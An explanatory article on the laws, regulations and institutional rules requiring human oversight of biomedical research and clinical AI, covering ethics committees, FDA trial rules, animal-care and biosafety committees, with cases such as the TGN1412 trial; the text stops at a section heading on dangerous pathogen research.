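# Why human oversight of biomedical research and clinical AI is required by law, regulation and institutional rules

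## What human oversight means and where medicine requires it

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can understand, check, stop or overrule what an AI system or a researcher does. Medicine requires it at many points. In the United States, a scientist seeking federal funding for an experiment must first pass review by a panel of other scientists, a company needs an ethics committee's approval before giving an untested compound to volunteers, and patients can get prescription drugs only through a licensed prescriber. Most of these rules are older than modern AI but still apply to work done with it, and legislators and regulators have begun to add rules specific to AI.

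Writers on AI usually mean something narrower by the term. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the system's risks. One or more people monitor its operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, a bystander does not count, and somebody has to give a particular person the job and train them for it. To intervene, that person needs enough understanding to see that something has gone wrong and enough control to change it. An institution that gives a person the responsibility without the control creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

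This definition fits a machine that is already running, but it hardly covers prior approval, which is how most research law works. A committee decides before the research starts and may never see the work in progress.

### Three forms of oversight

Prior approval is permission that a committee or regulator must give before an activity starts. Supervision of a running system means watching how it behaves over many cases, and correcting, retraining or stopping it when it goes wrong. In case-by-case review, a person checks one output or decision before it takes effect.

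A hospital tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, an example Gaube and colleagues use, can come under all three forms of oversight. A regulator authorizes its sale (prior approval). A clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance over time (supervision). A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient before anyone acts on it (case-by-case review). They can catch different mistakes. The radiologist may correct a missed haemorrhage without learning that the tool misses more of them than it did last year. The safety officer can see that pattern, but only after it has affected patients. The regulator judged the tool on evidence from before it reached this hospital.

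*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) distinguishes two forms of human oversight that are often confused. With a "human in the loop", staff look at each output and decide whether to use it. With a "human on the loop", the AI acts first and staff check afterwards, perhaps only a selection of cases or those the system has flagged as uncertain. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, make the same distinction within a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. At the middle level, software prepares an order and a clinician must authorize it before it goes out. One level up, the software acts within set limits and nobody authorizes the individual case. They grade each task in its workflow rather than the whole product, so the same software may need authorization for one task but not for another.

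Autonomous clinical AI, meaning AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a clinician reviewing each case, can therefore still be under human oversight. For example, a regulator may have approved it and a hospital may be monitoring it every day. It is harder to determine whether that oversight is enough.

Some bodies exercise more than one form of oversight. Every US research facility covered by the Animal Welfare Act must have an animal care committee, which reviews proposed experiments before they start, inspects the animal facilities at least every six months, and can suspend an experiment that departs from the approved description. These powers come from *§ 2.31 Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

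Review is meaningful when someone with the information, time and authority to change or reject the output examines each case. Simply having a person see each output does not guarantee much. In a commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen call for reviewers to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor can have the authority to reject an output but be discouraged from doing so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the doctor is liable for the delay if the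 tool turns out to be right.

Even a reviewer with time and authority is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

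### Where the rules come from, and who enforces them

Statutes have the most force. Congress passes them, and agencies and courts enforce them. The most important one for drug makers, *§ 355. New drugs* on the government site govinfo, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The European Union's AI Act is formally called a "regulation", but it belongs on this level too because the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted it, it binds companies directly, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

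In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers granted by a statute. It binds people much as a statute does, provided the agency has stayed within those powers. Often the statute sets the basic requirements and the regulation supplies the details. The Animal Welfare Act, as published on govinfo, requires each research facility to have a committee of at least three people that inspects twice a year. The Department of Agriculture's regulation sets out the detailed duty to approve experiments in advance or withhold approval. The FDA writes the regulations on drug trials and can enforce them directly with a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way.

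Guidance is an agency's published view of what its rules mean. The FDA's page *Guidances* describes these documents as recommendations that bind neither the agency nor the public, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. In practice, guidance probably carries more weight than that. Erika Lietzan, a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, wrote in *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020) that FDA lawyers use the agency's rules on guidance to force a review of decisions that deviate from it. She added that, in her experience, staff take this seriously. This is one person's account, but a plausible one. Guidance can also change quickly. On January 29, 2026, the FDA replaced a 23-day-old version of its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information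 or recommendations about a patient, with the current one.

Funding conditions bind only those who accept the money, and the funder enforces them by refusing or withdrawing it. Congress has written some of the most important conditions into statute, including a provision, reprinted by CustomsMobile, for animal care committees at every institution that does biomedical research with Public Health Service funds. Under the Animal Welfare Act, the agency funding a project must suspend or revoke its support if the treatment of animals stays below standard after notice and a chance to correct it. Losing that support may well be a greater threat than a fine to a laboratory that depends on grants.

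Professional licensing governs individuals. In the United States, each state decides who may practise medicine, nursing or pharmacy, and its licensing boards can discipline practitioners or revoke their licences. Federal rules rely on those decisions. For example, when the FDA writes about software for a "health care professional", it means someone whom a state, territory or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified.

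The last kind of rule is an institution's own policy, which a hospital or university writes and enforces on its staff. Duke Health, for example, runs an AI Evaluation & Governance Program. Such a policy can add to legal requirements but cannot remove them. Under the animal care regulation, for instance, officials of a research facility may reject an experiment that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not.

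Below regulation, this ranking by legal force is only approximate. Guidance is not binding, but it interprets rules that bind whole industries. A licensing board draws its power from state statutes and can end a career, but it has authority only over the people it licenses.

### An AI system proposes a drug

Suppose an AI system in a university laboratory proposes a new molecule for a fatal lung disease. No animal or person has ever received it. The system may have ranked a million candidates, and none of the rules in the table below required anybody's permission for that. Chemists can also make the molecule and test it on cells without asking the FDA, because the drug-trial regulations, *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, exempt a drug intended only for test-tube experiments or laboratory animals if it is shipped under the right rules. The rules first require a decision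 when the laboratory seeks federal money or wants to use live animals or human volunteers. In the table, "U.S.C." is the code of federal statutes and "CFR" the code of federal regulations.

| Decision point | Who decides | What waits for the decision | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant panel | Expert reviewers, then an advisory council | Money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Statute: 42 U.S.C. 289a and 289a-1 |
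| Animal care committee | At least three members, including a veterinarian and an outsider | Experiments on animals | Statute: 7 U.S.C. 2143; regulation: 9 CFR 2.31 |
| Regulator's review of the first human trial | FDA | The first dose in a person | Regulation: 21 CFR part 312 |
| Ethics committee | Institutional review board (IRB) | The start of the trial | Regulation: 21 CFR part 56 |
| Participant's consent | The volunteer | That volunteer's part in the trial | Regulation: 21 CFR part 50 |
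| Marketing approval | FDA | Sale of the drug | Statute: 21 U.S.C. 355 |
| Prescriber | A licensed clinician | One patient's treatment | State licensing law |

Grant review comes first only if the laboratory wants public money. A company that pays for its own research skips this step. At the NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, two groups review each application. According to NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*, the first assesses scientific and technical merit, and the second, an advisory council, assesses relevance to the mission of the institute that would fund the work. The regulations on govinfo define the first group as consisting mainly of experts from outside government. The statute printed after *§ 289a. Peer review requirements* on govinfo bars the government from funding a proposal unless a majority of the reviewers and a majority of the council's voting members have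 recommended it.

The FDA, by contrast, permits a first human trial by not objecting to it. The sponsor, the person or organization that initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it, submits an investigational new drug application. Under Part 312, the application takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency imposes a hold, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk. Investigators may not give anyone the drug until the application takes effect.

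By contrast, an ethics committee must expressly approve the trial and continue to review it, under *Part 56—Institutional Review Boards*, reprinted by FindLaw. A sponsor can approach the committee before or after the FDA application takes effect, as Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains, but one body's agreement does not replace the other's.

In five of the seven rows, someone approves a plan, a proposal or a product in advance. The other two, the volunteer's consent and the clinician's prescription, each concern one particular person, and the prescriber has considerable freedom. Part 312 does not apply when a doctor, in the ordinary practice of medicine, uses an approved drug for a condition its label does not mention. If the lung drug reaches the market, a doctor who thinks it might help a patient with scarred kidneys can prescribe it without a new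 trial application.

### Rules that ignore the tool and rules that name it

The rules in the table apply regardless of who or what thought of the molecule, and the duties fall on people and institutions. Part 312 defines the investigator as "an individual who actually conducts a clinical investigation", and the animal care regulation requires the principal investigator's written assurance that the experiments do not needlessly repeat earlier ones. An AI system could draft that assurance, but the investigator must still give it and answer the committee's questions about it. These rules mostly took shape in the 1980s: the FDA's ethics committee rules date from 1981, the grant-review statute and the animal committees from 1985, and the drug-trial regulations from 1987. They carry over to AI because they regulate money, animals, volunteers and products rather than the source of an idea.

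The newer clinical rules, by contrast, cover the software itself. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support covers what a clinician needs to know about a program, including any AI methods in it, before relying on its advice. So if a hospital buys software that recommends the lung drug to its doctors, regulators will have questions about that software. The drug rules test the molecule rather than the system that found it, even though that system may be far more sophisticated than the hospital's software.

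Whether medicine should keep requiring human oversight depends largely on three arguments. Supporters say that people catch errors a machine or an over-eager researcher would let through, and that someone must answer for a decision that can injure a patient or volunteer, which software cannot do. Critics reply that people die because mandatory oversight delays treatments that would have helped them.

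## Ethics committees and consent in research on people

In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people, most of them doctors, of crimes that included freezing, infecting and poisoning concentration camp prisoners in the name of research. The judgment set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject consents voluntarily, and everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of that consent. The Code relies on the subject's consent and the scientist's conscience, and does not require review by a committee.

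Neither an ethics committee nor informed consent protected the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progresses without treatment. Staff told the men they were getting care for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. In 1969 the government convened a panel of medical experts, from the researchers' own profession, to consider whether the study should continue, and the panel advised that it should. The study stopped only in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee, took the story to the press.

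Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. It required institutions seeking Public Health Service money for research on people to have a review board, and it set up a national commission to identify ethical principles for such research. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means limiting harm and seeking benefit. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, which Tuskegee had not done. The report still has some legal force because *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agency heads to act consistently with Belmont's principles when they decide whether the rules cover a particular activity.

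### What the committee must find before it approves

That regulation is the Common Rule, subpart A of 45 CFR part 46. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it dates from 1991, when 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The current version has applied since January 2019. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for its own study may fall outside it. But if the study tests a drug or device, the FDA's parallel rules on consent (21 CFR part 50) and ethics committees (part 56) apply regardless of who funds it.

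An IRB must have at least five members with varying backgrounds, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020). At least one must have no other connection to the institution, personally or through close family. One member's main concerns must be scientific and another's nonscientific. HHS and the FDA have almost identical wording on this, yet their guidance differs on who counts as a scientist, as SACHRP's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* points out. (SACHRP is the committee that advises the HHS secretary on protecting research participants.)

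Section 46.111 of the Common Rule lists what the members must find. The Justice Department's version, in the eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, has seven requirements, and a study has to meet all of them:

1. The design is sound, exposes participants to no unnecessary risk and, where appropriate, uses procedures they would undergo anyway.
2. The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
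3. The selection of participants is equitable.
4. The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative.
5. They will document that consent.
6. Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.
7. Where appropriate, it protects privacy and confidentiality.

Participants who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence need additional safeguards. The FDA's criteria for approving research are similar, with a further condition for studies on children (FindLaw, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, 2025).

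A committee can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. According to the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024), it can also suspend or end its approval later if the researchers depart from its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Where the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or a routine examination, the chair or an experienced member may review certain kinds of study alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), that reviewer can approve a study, but only the full committee can refuse one.

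According to AmeriCorps (2024), a federal service agency that has adopted the Common Rule, investigators seeking consent must give people enough opportunity to discuss and consider taking part, and must tell them what a reasonable person would want to know, in language they can understand. A committee may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. This exception matters for AI because studies of large collections of medical records often rely on it.

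### The duties of a named investigator

The committee approves the study, but one individual at each site is responsible for running it. The FDA's drug-trial regulations list that person's duties.

| The investigator must | Source |
|---|---|
| Sign a statement promising to conduct or supervise the trial personally | 21 CFR 312.53 |
| Protect the rights, safety and welfare of participants in their care | 21 CFR 312.60 |
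| Obtain informed consent | 21 CFR 50.20 and 312.60 |
| Give the drug only under their own supervision, or that of a colleague responsible to them | 21 CFR 312.61 |
| Report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately | 21 CFR 312.64 |
| Make sure an IRB reviews the trial, and change nothing without its approval unless someone is in immediate danger | 21 CFR 312.66 |

The FDA can bar an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks these rules from receiving experimental drugs. This penalty would hardly work on software. If an AI system suggests a dose increase within an approved trial and a volunteer is hurt, the person who signed the statement has to explain why they followed the suggestion.

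The international ICH E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practice, which drug regulators and the industry agreed in January 2025, similarly allows investigators to delegate tasks, including to outside companies, but they keep ultimate responsibility and must supervise. Under the guideline, the safeguards around a trial's computer systems should match the risk to participants and to the results. The guideline isn't binding in the United States, but a company that ignored it would struggle to persuade the FDA to trust its data.

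The World Medical Association, which represents doctors rather than governments, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, added a provision for independent committees in 1975 and most recently revised it in October 2024. The 2024 version uses the word "participants" instead of "subjects", extends its principles beyond physicians to everyone involved in medical research, and calls for at least one member of the general public on each ethics committee. It also holds researchers responsible for protecting participants even after they have consented.

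The European Union has put similar requirements into binding law. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, a sponsor submits one application for all the member states where it wants to run a trial. The states assess the science together, and each one then assesses consent, recruitment and the suitability of its local investigators. A trial can't go ahead in a country whose ethics committee has validly refused it. A layperson must take part in the assessment. A qualified member of the research team must also interview each volunteer before they consent, so a chatbot could help explain the trial but could not replace the interview.

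These duties bind the people who run a trial much more tightly than those who pay for it. In 2025 the NIH cut off funding to many projects, some with patients already enrolled. Simon (2026) argues in *Cuts That Will Never Heal* that this showed how little protects trial participants when the government ends funding for policy reasons. An investigator's promise to look after a volunteer for the length of the study may depend on a grant that someone else can cancel.

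### Does the argument from consent need a human judge?

The usual case for ethics committees starts from consent and runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may expose a person to risk for the sake of research without that person's informed agreement.
2. People sometimes agree by mistake or under pressure.
3. The researcher, who wants the study to go ahead, is badly placed to notice.
4. So someone independent must judge the risk, and how the researcher will ask for consent, before anyone takes part.

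None of these steps, as written, requires the judge to be human. The demand for agreement concerns the participant. Agreement can indeed go wrong. Patients often assume that doctors have picked the experimental treatment because it suits them best, when a computer assigned it at random. But they would be just as mistaken if software reviewed the protocol. Independence isn't unique to people either. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early clinical trials, notes that some IRBs are for-profit companies. A reviewer whose employer wants repeat business from sponsors might be less independent than a program that no sponsor had built or paid for.

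The argument requires a human only if we add an assumption about who has the standing to decide that a risk is reasonable. Some of the findings in section 46.111 are largely factual. Software could check whether a consent form contains the required information, and perhaps whether a safer procedure would answer the same question. But even a perfect prediction of who would suffer liver failure would not settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is reasonable for the sake of a slightly better asthma drug. Somebody has to choose how much risk to ask of other people, and it is natural to want that choice made by people who could be volunteers themselves and who can be made to explain it. This would also explain why every committee includes a nonscientist.

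A legislature could set the acceptable levels of risk in advance and let software apply them. This is reasonable for routine studies, and the definition of minimal risk already works a little like it. People would still make the judgment, but earlier and for many studies at once. This approach would work less well for a new kind of drug, because nobody knows the probabilities that such a rule would need.

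Consent alone doesn't fully explain the committee's power either. If a well-informed adult under no pressure wants to join a dangerous trial, the argument above gives a committee a reason to check how the researcher asked, but not obviously a reason to refuse approval. Section 46.111 still requires refusal if the risk is unreasonable, however willing the volunteer. Here the law relies on Belmont's principle of beneficence as well as on respect for persons. When a committee waives consent, its judgment replaces the participant's own. The case for human judges seems strongest there, because nobody else in the process speaks for the person whose body or records the researchers will use.

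The law mostly implies that reviewers must be human without stating it. The EU regulation refers to the "persons" who assess an application. The Common Rule has no clause requiring IRB members to be human, but it mentions their backgrounds, concerns and immediate families, which would make little sense for software. Committees can probably use AI tools to help prepare their reviews, and some already do, but under these texts the members must make the decision.

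### The TGN1412 trial

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells called T cells. Two others received a placebo. The British regulator had authorized the trial, an ethics committee had approved it, and the men had consented. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had caused no apparent harm in monkeys. Within 90 minutes all six were having a severe inflammatory reaction, and within a day they were critically ill with failing organs. All six survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

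The regulator's investigation found no contamination or dosing error. The drug had acted on human cells in a way the animal tests hadn't predicted. But the plan was also riskier than it needed to be. Staff had infused the men about ten minutes apart, too quickly to see how one reacted before dosing the next. The starting dose was based on what monkeys could tolerate, and later estimates suggested it was enough to occupy around 90% of the antibody's targets in a human body.

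An expert group under the pharmacologist Gordon Duff recommended that developers of high-risk drugs start at the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, and that they treat one volunteer first, then wait before treating another. The European Medicines Agency adopted this approach in a 2007 guideline. It had to widen the guideline in 2017, after a trial in Rennes, France, in which one volunteer died and others were seriously injured. That trial had passed its reviews too. The injuries came after repeated doses, a stage the 2007 guideline covered in much less detail. Staff gave the other volunteers in the group another dose the morning after the first man went to hospital.

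Approval by a human committee did not make the TGN1412 trial safe. Everyone whose approval the law required had given it, and the volunteers' consent could only be as good as the information behind it. Software would not necessarily have done better. A system trained on earlier antibody trials might well have approved the same dose, since very few earlier drugs worked the way TGN1412 did. It might also have flagged the ten-minute intervals between volunteers' doses, which could be questioned without any knowledge of immunology. The disaster led to protective rules that a machine could help to check, but people had to decide that the added protection justified longer trials and less convenient dosing.

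### When a study of clinical AI counts as research on people

Whether an AI study needs ethics committee review depends on definitions written mostly with other kinds of research in mind. The Common Rule applies only if the study is research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The study must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. A study that meets both conditions may still be exempt.

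Suppose a university hospital with a federal grant tests whether an AI sepsis alarm saves lives by showing doctors the alarm for only half of its emergency patients, chosen at random. This is human-subjects research, and also a clinical trial, because the investigators assign people to an intervention and measure their health afterwards. The doctors may be subjects too if the investigators record how they respond to the alarms.

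Suppose a second group at the university trains a model to predict sepsis from 200,000 old patient records. The hospital has removed the names and other identifiers, the researchers can't readily work out whose records they have, and nobody intervenes or interacts with a patient. Under the Common Rule this study has no human subjects, so no IRB needs to approve it, even if its model is later used as the alarm in the first study.

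Small changes to a study can affect what oversight it needs. If researchers receive records with names attached, they are working with human subjects, but the study may well be exempt because a federal health privacy law, HIPAA, already covers the data. In that case patients must authorize the use of their records, or an IRB or privacy board must waive the requirement. Either decision concerns privacy rather than the merits of the research. Under SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), a hospital testing software on its own data can claim it isn't doing research only if nobody intends to use the algorithm beyond the original dataset. If the aim is a tool for other patients, SACHRP thinks the work deserves the same oversight as developing a diagnostic test.

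The definition of a human subject covers information "about" a person. SACHRP also rejected the argument that face photographs collected to train a model aren't about anyone because the researcher has no interest in the individuals. The committee replied that the regulation was never meant to require that kind of inquiry, which would only make decisions about exemptions harder.

The distinction between the two sepsis studies makes more sense when the danger lies in what researchers do to patients than when it lies in the data. Researchers can sometimes identify people by combining datasets that contain no names, and a model can infer things about patients that they never told anyone. Since 2018, the Common Rule has partly provided for this by requiring federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means, first within a year and then at least every four years. In October 2022, SACHRP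 called the re-examination overdue. In the committee's view, much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting the people whose data it uses.

Harm to groups is another gap. A model trained mostly on white patients may work badly for everyone else, including people who were never in the dataset. Yet under section 46.111, committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, though they may count the value of the knowledge gained as a benefit. SACHRP objects to this asymmetry, which looks hard to defend for AI, where the main purpose of a study is often to build something that hospitals will use on other people. One argument for the restriction is that an IRB that could refuse a study because of how society might someday use its results would have very wide power over science. Five members at one hospital are also poorly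 placed to judge those future uses. SACHRP itself thought that many of these harms would be better handled at the federal level.

### What US officials have said so far

SACHRP approved statements on AI in July and October 2022, but HHS describes that year's recommendations as advisory and not its official policy. In 2024 the department's Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI*, on the ethical and practical questions. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question for policymakers whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable data researchers use to build AI. The FDA's 2022 proposal to bring its own rules into line with the Common Rule also remained unfinished. The ordinary definitions therefore still determine which AI studies an ethics committee reviews. The EU's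 AI Act doesn't fill this gap in Europe, because it exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research.

Some reviewers want a review method designed for AI. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) write that traditional IRBs struggle to keep pace with it, which can leave gaps in risk assessment and delay reviews. They propose matching the review to a project's stage of development and its potential effect on people. That seems sensible for the sepsis model, which might need little scrutiny while it runs on old records and a great deal once doctors act on its output.

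The US government is currently considering ways to reduce the burden of review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says that the department is considering revising the Common Rule to widen exemptions for some low-risk research and allow more flexibility over trivial changes to a study. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from the APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. The FDA is considering whether to require a single IRB for trials at several sites, as the Common Rule already does for most federally funded studies. That would end repeated reviews of the same protocol while keeping a human committee.

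HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions by early October 2026, when Avi Blizovsky (2026) examined the plan in an article for the Israeli science site Hayadan. According to Blizovsky, the department concedes in its own agenda that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. Studies of existing medical data are obvious candidates for a low-risk exemption, so the revision could well exempt more AI research from committee review. Whether that matters will depend largely on the details, especially whether researchers can decide for themselves that their study is exempt.

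## Permission for experiments on animals and for hazardous biology

An animal cannot consent to an experiment or withdraw from one as a human volunteer can, so someone else has to protect it. In the United States this is mainly the job of the animal care committee (IACUC). Two statutes require these committees, and they cover different animals.

The Animal Welfare Act applies regardless of who funds the work, but it covers only some warm-blooded species, including dogs, cats, monkeys, rabbits and hamsters. In 2002, Congress explicitly excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research. By most estimates, mice and rats make up well over 90% of the mammals in American laboratories.

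The Health Research Extension Act of 1985 fills part of the gap for institutions that take Public Health Service money, most of which comes from the NIH. The detailed rules are in NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015), which covers all live vertebrates, including mice, fish and frogs. *Animal Research Regulations in the US*, a guide from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, explains that the rules therefore depend on both the species and the funder.

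| Rules | Whose money | Animals covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Animal Welfare Act | Anyone's | Many warm-blooded species | Mice, rats and birds bred for research; cold-blooded animals; farm animals in agricultural studies |
| US Public Health Service Policy | Public Health Service agencies, including NIH | All live vertebrates | Invertebrates; work without this funding |
| EU Directive 2010/63 | Anyone's | Live vertebrates, and cephalopods such as octopuses | Other invertebrates |
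| UK Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Anyone's | Live vertebrates and cephalopods | Other invertebrates |

The lung drug that an AI system proposed would probably be tested in mice first. A university using an NIH grant would need its committee's approval for the experiment. A company paying for the same experiment itself would not need permission under either US statute, although many companies set up a committee to gain accreditation.

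### What an American committee decides

The Public Health Service Policy requires the committee to have at least five members, two more than the Animal Welfare Act requires. They must include a veterinarian, a scientist experienced in animal research, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. One person can fill two of these roles, but the committee must still have at least five members. The institution must also give the NIH a written Animal Welfare Assurance that describes its programme and is valid for no more than five years. Under NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements*, the institution may not begin work on live vertebrates or charge costs to the grant without both the Assurance and the committee's approval.

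Most animal care committees can review a proposal without a full meeting. Under the eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, every member receives a list of the proposals, and any member can insist on a full meeting. If nobody does, the chair can pick one qualified member, who may approve the proposal or require changes but cannot reject it. The committee may bring in consultants, who have no vote. It must fully review each project at least every three years.

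The investigator has to explain why the work needs animals, and why it needs this species and this number. If a procedure may cause more than slight or momentary pain, they must also describe how they searched for alternatives. The committee checks that the plan minimizes pain and distress. It can accept a painful experiment without anaesthetic if the investigator justifies this in writing on scientific grounds.

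These requirements draw on the "three Rs", which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. Replacement means using a method that needs no animals, such as cultured cells or a computer model. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same information. Refinement means changing the procedure or the housing so that each animal suffers less. The US principles reprinted with the Public Health Service Policy contain all three ideas without using the names, and since 1985 they have included an instruction for investigators to consider mathematical models and computer simulation.

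The committee does not have to decide whether the knowledge is worth the suffering. The Animal Welfare Act regulation does not include that comparison in its approval criteria, and it generally bars committees from setting standards for research design. The US principles call for "due consideration" of a procedure's relevance to health, knowledge or the good of society, but they do not make this a test that a project can fail.

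### Weighing harm against benefit in Europe

Under EU Directive 2010/63, a public authority must judge before a project starts whether its expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals, taking ethical considerations into account. The authority classes each procedure as non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), mild, moderate or severe, and normally has 40 working days to decide. Except in rare cases, countries must forbid procedures causing severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. Projects that use monkeys or involve severe procedures also get a retrospective assessment, which compares the harm and the results with what the researchers predicted.

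The UK makes the same comparison within a system of three Home Office licences, all of which an experiment normally needs. A personal licence permits a named individual with the required training to carry out particular kinds of procedure. A project licence permits a programme of work, and officials weigh harm against benefit when deciding whether to grant it. An establishment licence covers the premises.

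Without the European test, a committee could approve a well-run but painful experiment on a question that hardly matters, assuming that funders would already have rejected unimportant work. But the harm and benefit are hard to compare. The harm is fairly predictable and happens to identifiable animals, while the benefit of basic research may take decades to appear, if it ever does. A reviewer who wants to approve a project can nearly always imagine a future treatment it might lead to.

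The reason for having a human judge is also less clear in animal research than in research on people. People who set the acceptable risk for volunteers could be volunteers themselves, but members of an animal committee will never be subjects of the experiments they review. The better reason is probably political. People disagree about how much animal suffering their society should accept for the sake of medicine, and they can question or replace those who decide.

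Committees don't make these judgments very consistently. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested this in a 2001 study in *Science*. Fifty American committees each supplied three animal behaviour proposals that they had recently reviewed, and a committee at another institution reviewed each one again. The two committees agreed no more than chance would predict, even about painful procedures. The second committee lacked local knowledge and couldn't question the investigator, which must explain some of the disagreement. The study is also 25 years old and covered one field. Still, its results make it hard to argue that approval shows much more than one committee's satisfaction with a project. Review may do more good earlier, when investigators improve a plan because they know that a veterinarian will read it.

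### The FDA's move away from animal tests

For decades, drug companies tested on animals partly because the law required it. Congress removed the explicit requirement in December 2022 with the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which lets companies support a first human trial with cell-based tests or computer models instead. Companies largely continued to test on animals, since they still had to convince the FDA that a drug was reasonably safe and its reviewers were familiar with animal data.

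In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. The plan started with monoclonal antibodies, a class that includes TGN1412, which seemed safe in monkeys but proved dangerous in people in 2006. The FDA's proposed alternatives include miniature organs grown from human cells and AI models that predict toxicity. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let developers skip the usual six-month monkey study for many antibodies that bind a single target.

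By late 2026 the move away from animal testing still consisted mainly of guidance and agreements over particular drugs, and most new compounds were still tested in animals before a first human trial. A company that omits monkey studies has to persuade FDA reviewers that its other evidence is good enough. Replacing an animal study with software removes one human decision, because an animal care committee has nothing to approve. More then depends on the FDA scientists who judge whether the model's predictions hold for a drug unlike those it was trained on.

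### Biosafety committees

Some experiments endanger people who never agreed to take part, such as laboratory staff and neighbours. NIH's guidelines require an institutional biosafety committee for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The committee has at least five members, including two outsiders who represent the surrounding community, and it checks containment, facilities and staff training. Riskier work cannot start until the committee approves it. Some low-risk work can start as soon as the investigator notifies the committee, and some is exempt.

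According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that receives NIH funding for such research must, as a condition of that funding, apply the NIH guidelines to all of it, including projects that others fund. Since June 2025, it must also publish its biosafety committee's meeting minutes. A private company without NIH funding does not have to follow the guidelines, but the NIH encourages it to.

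The guidelines cover only work that uses a particular technique, so ordinary work with a natural disease-causing virus can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft replacement that would cover biohazards generally, including natural pathogens and toxins that threaten human health. NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026) shows that the draft would also relax some reviews by letting one or a few committee members approve certain lower-risk experiments for the whole committee, which the current guidelines forbid. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and the new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

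### The ban on funding dangerous pathogen research

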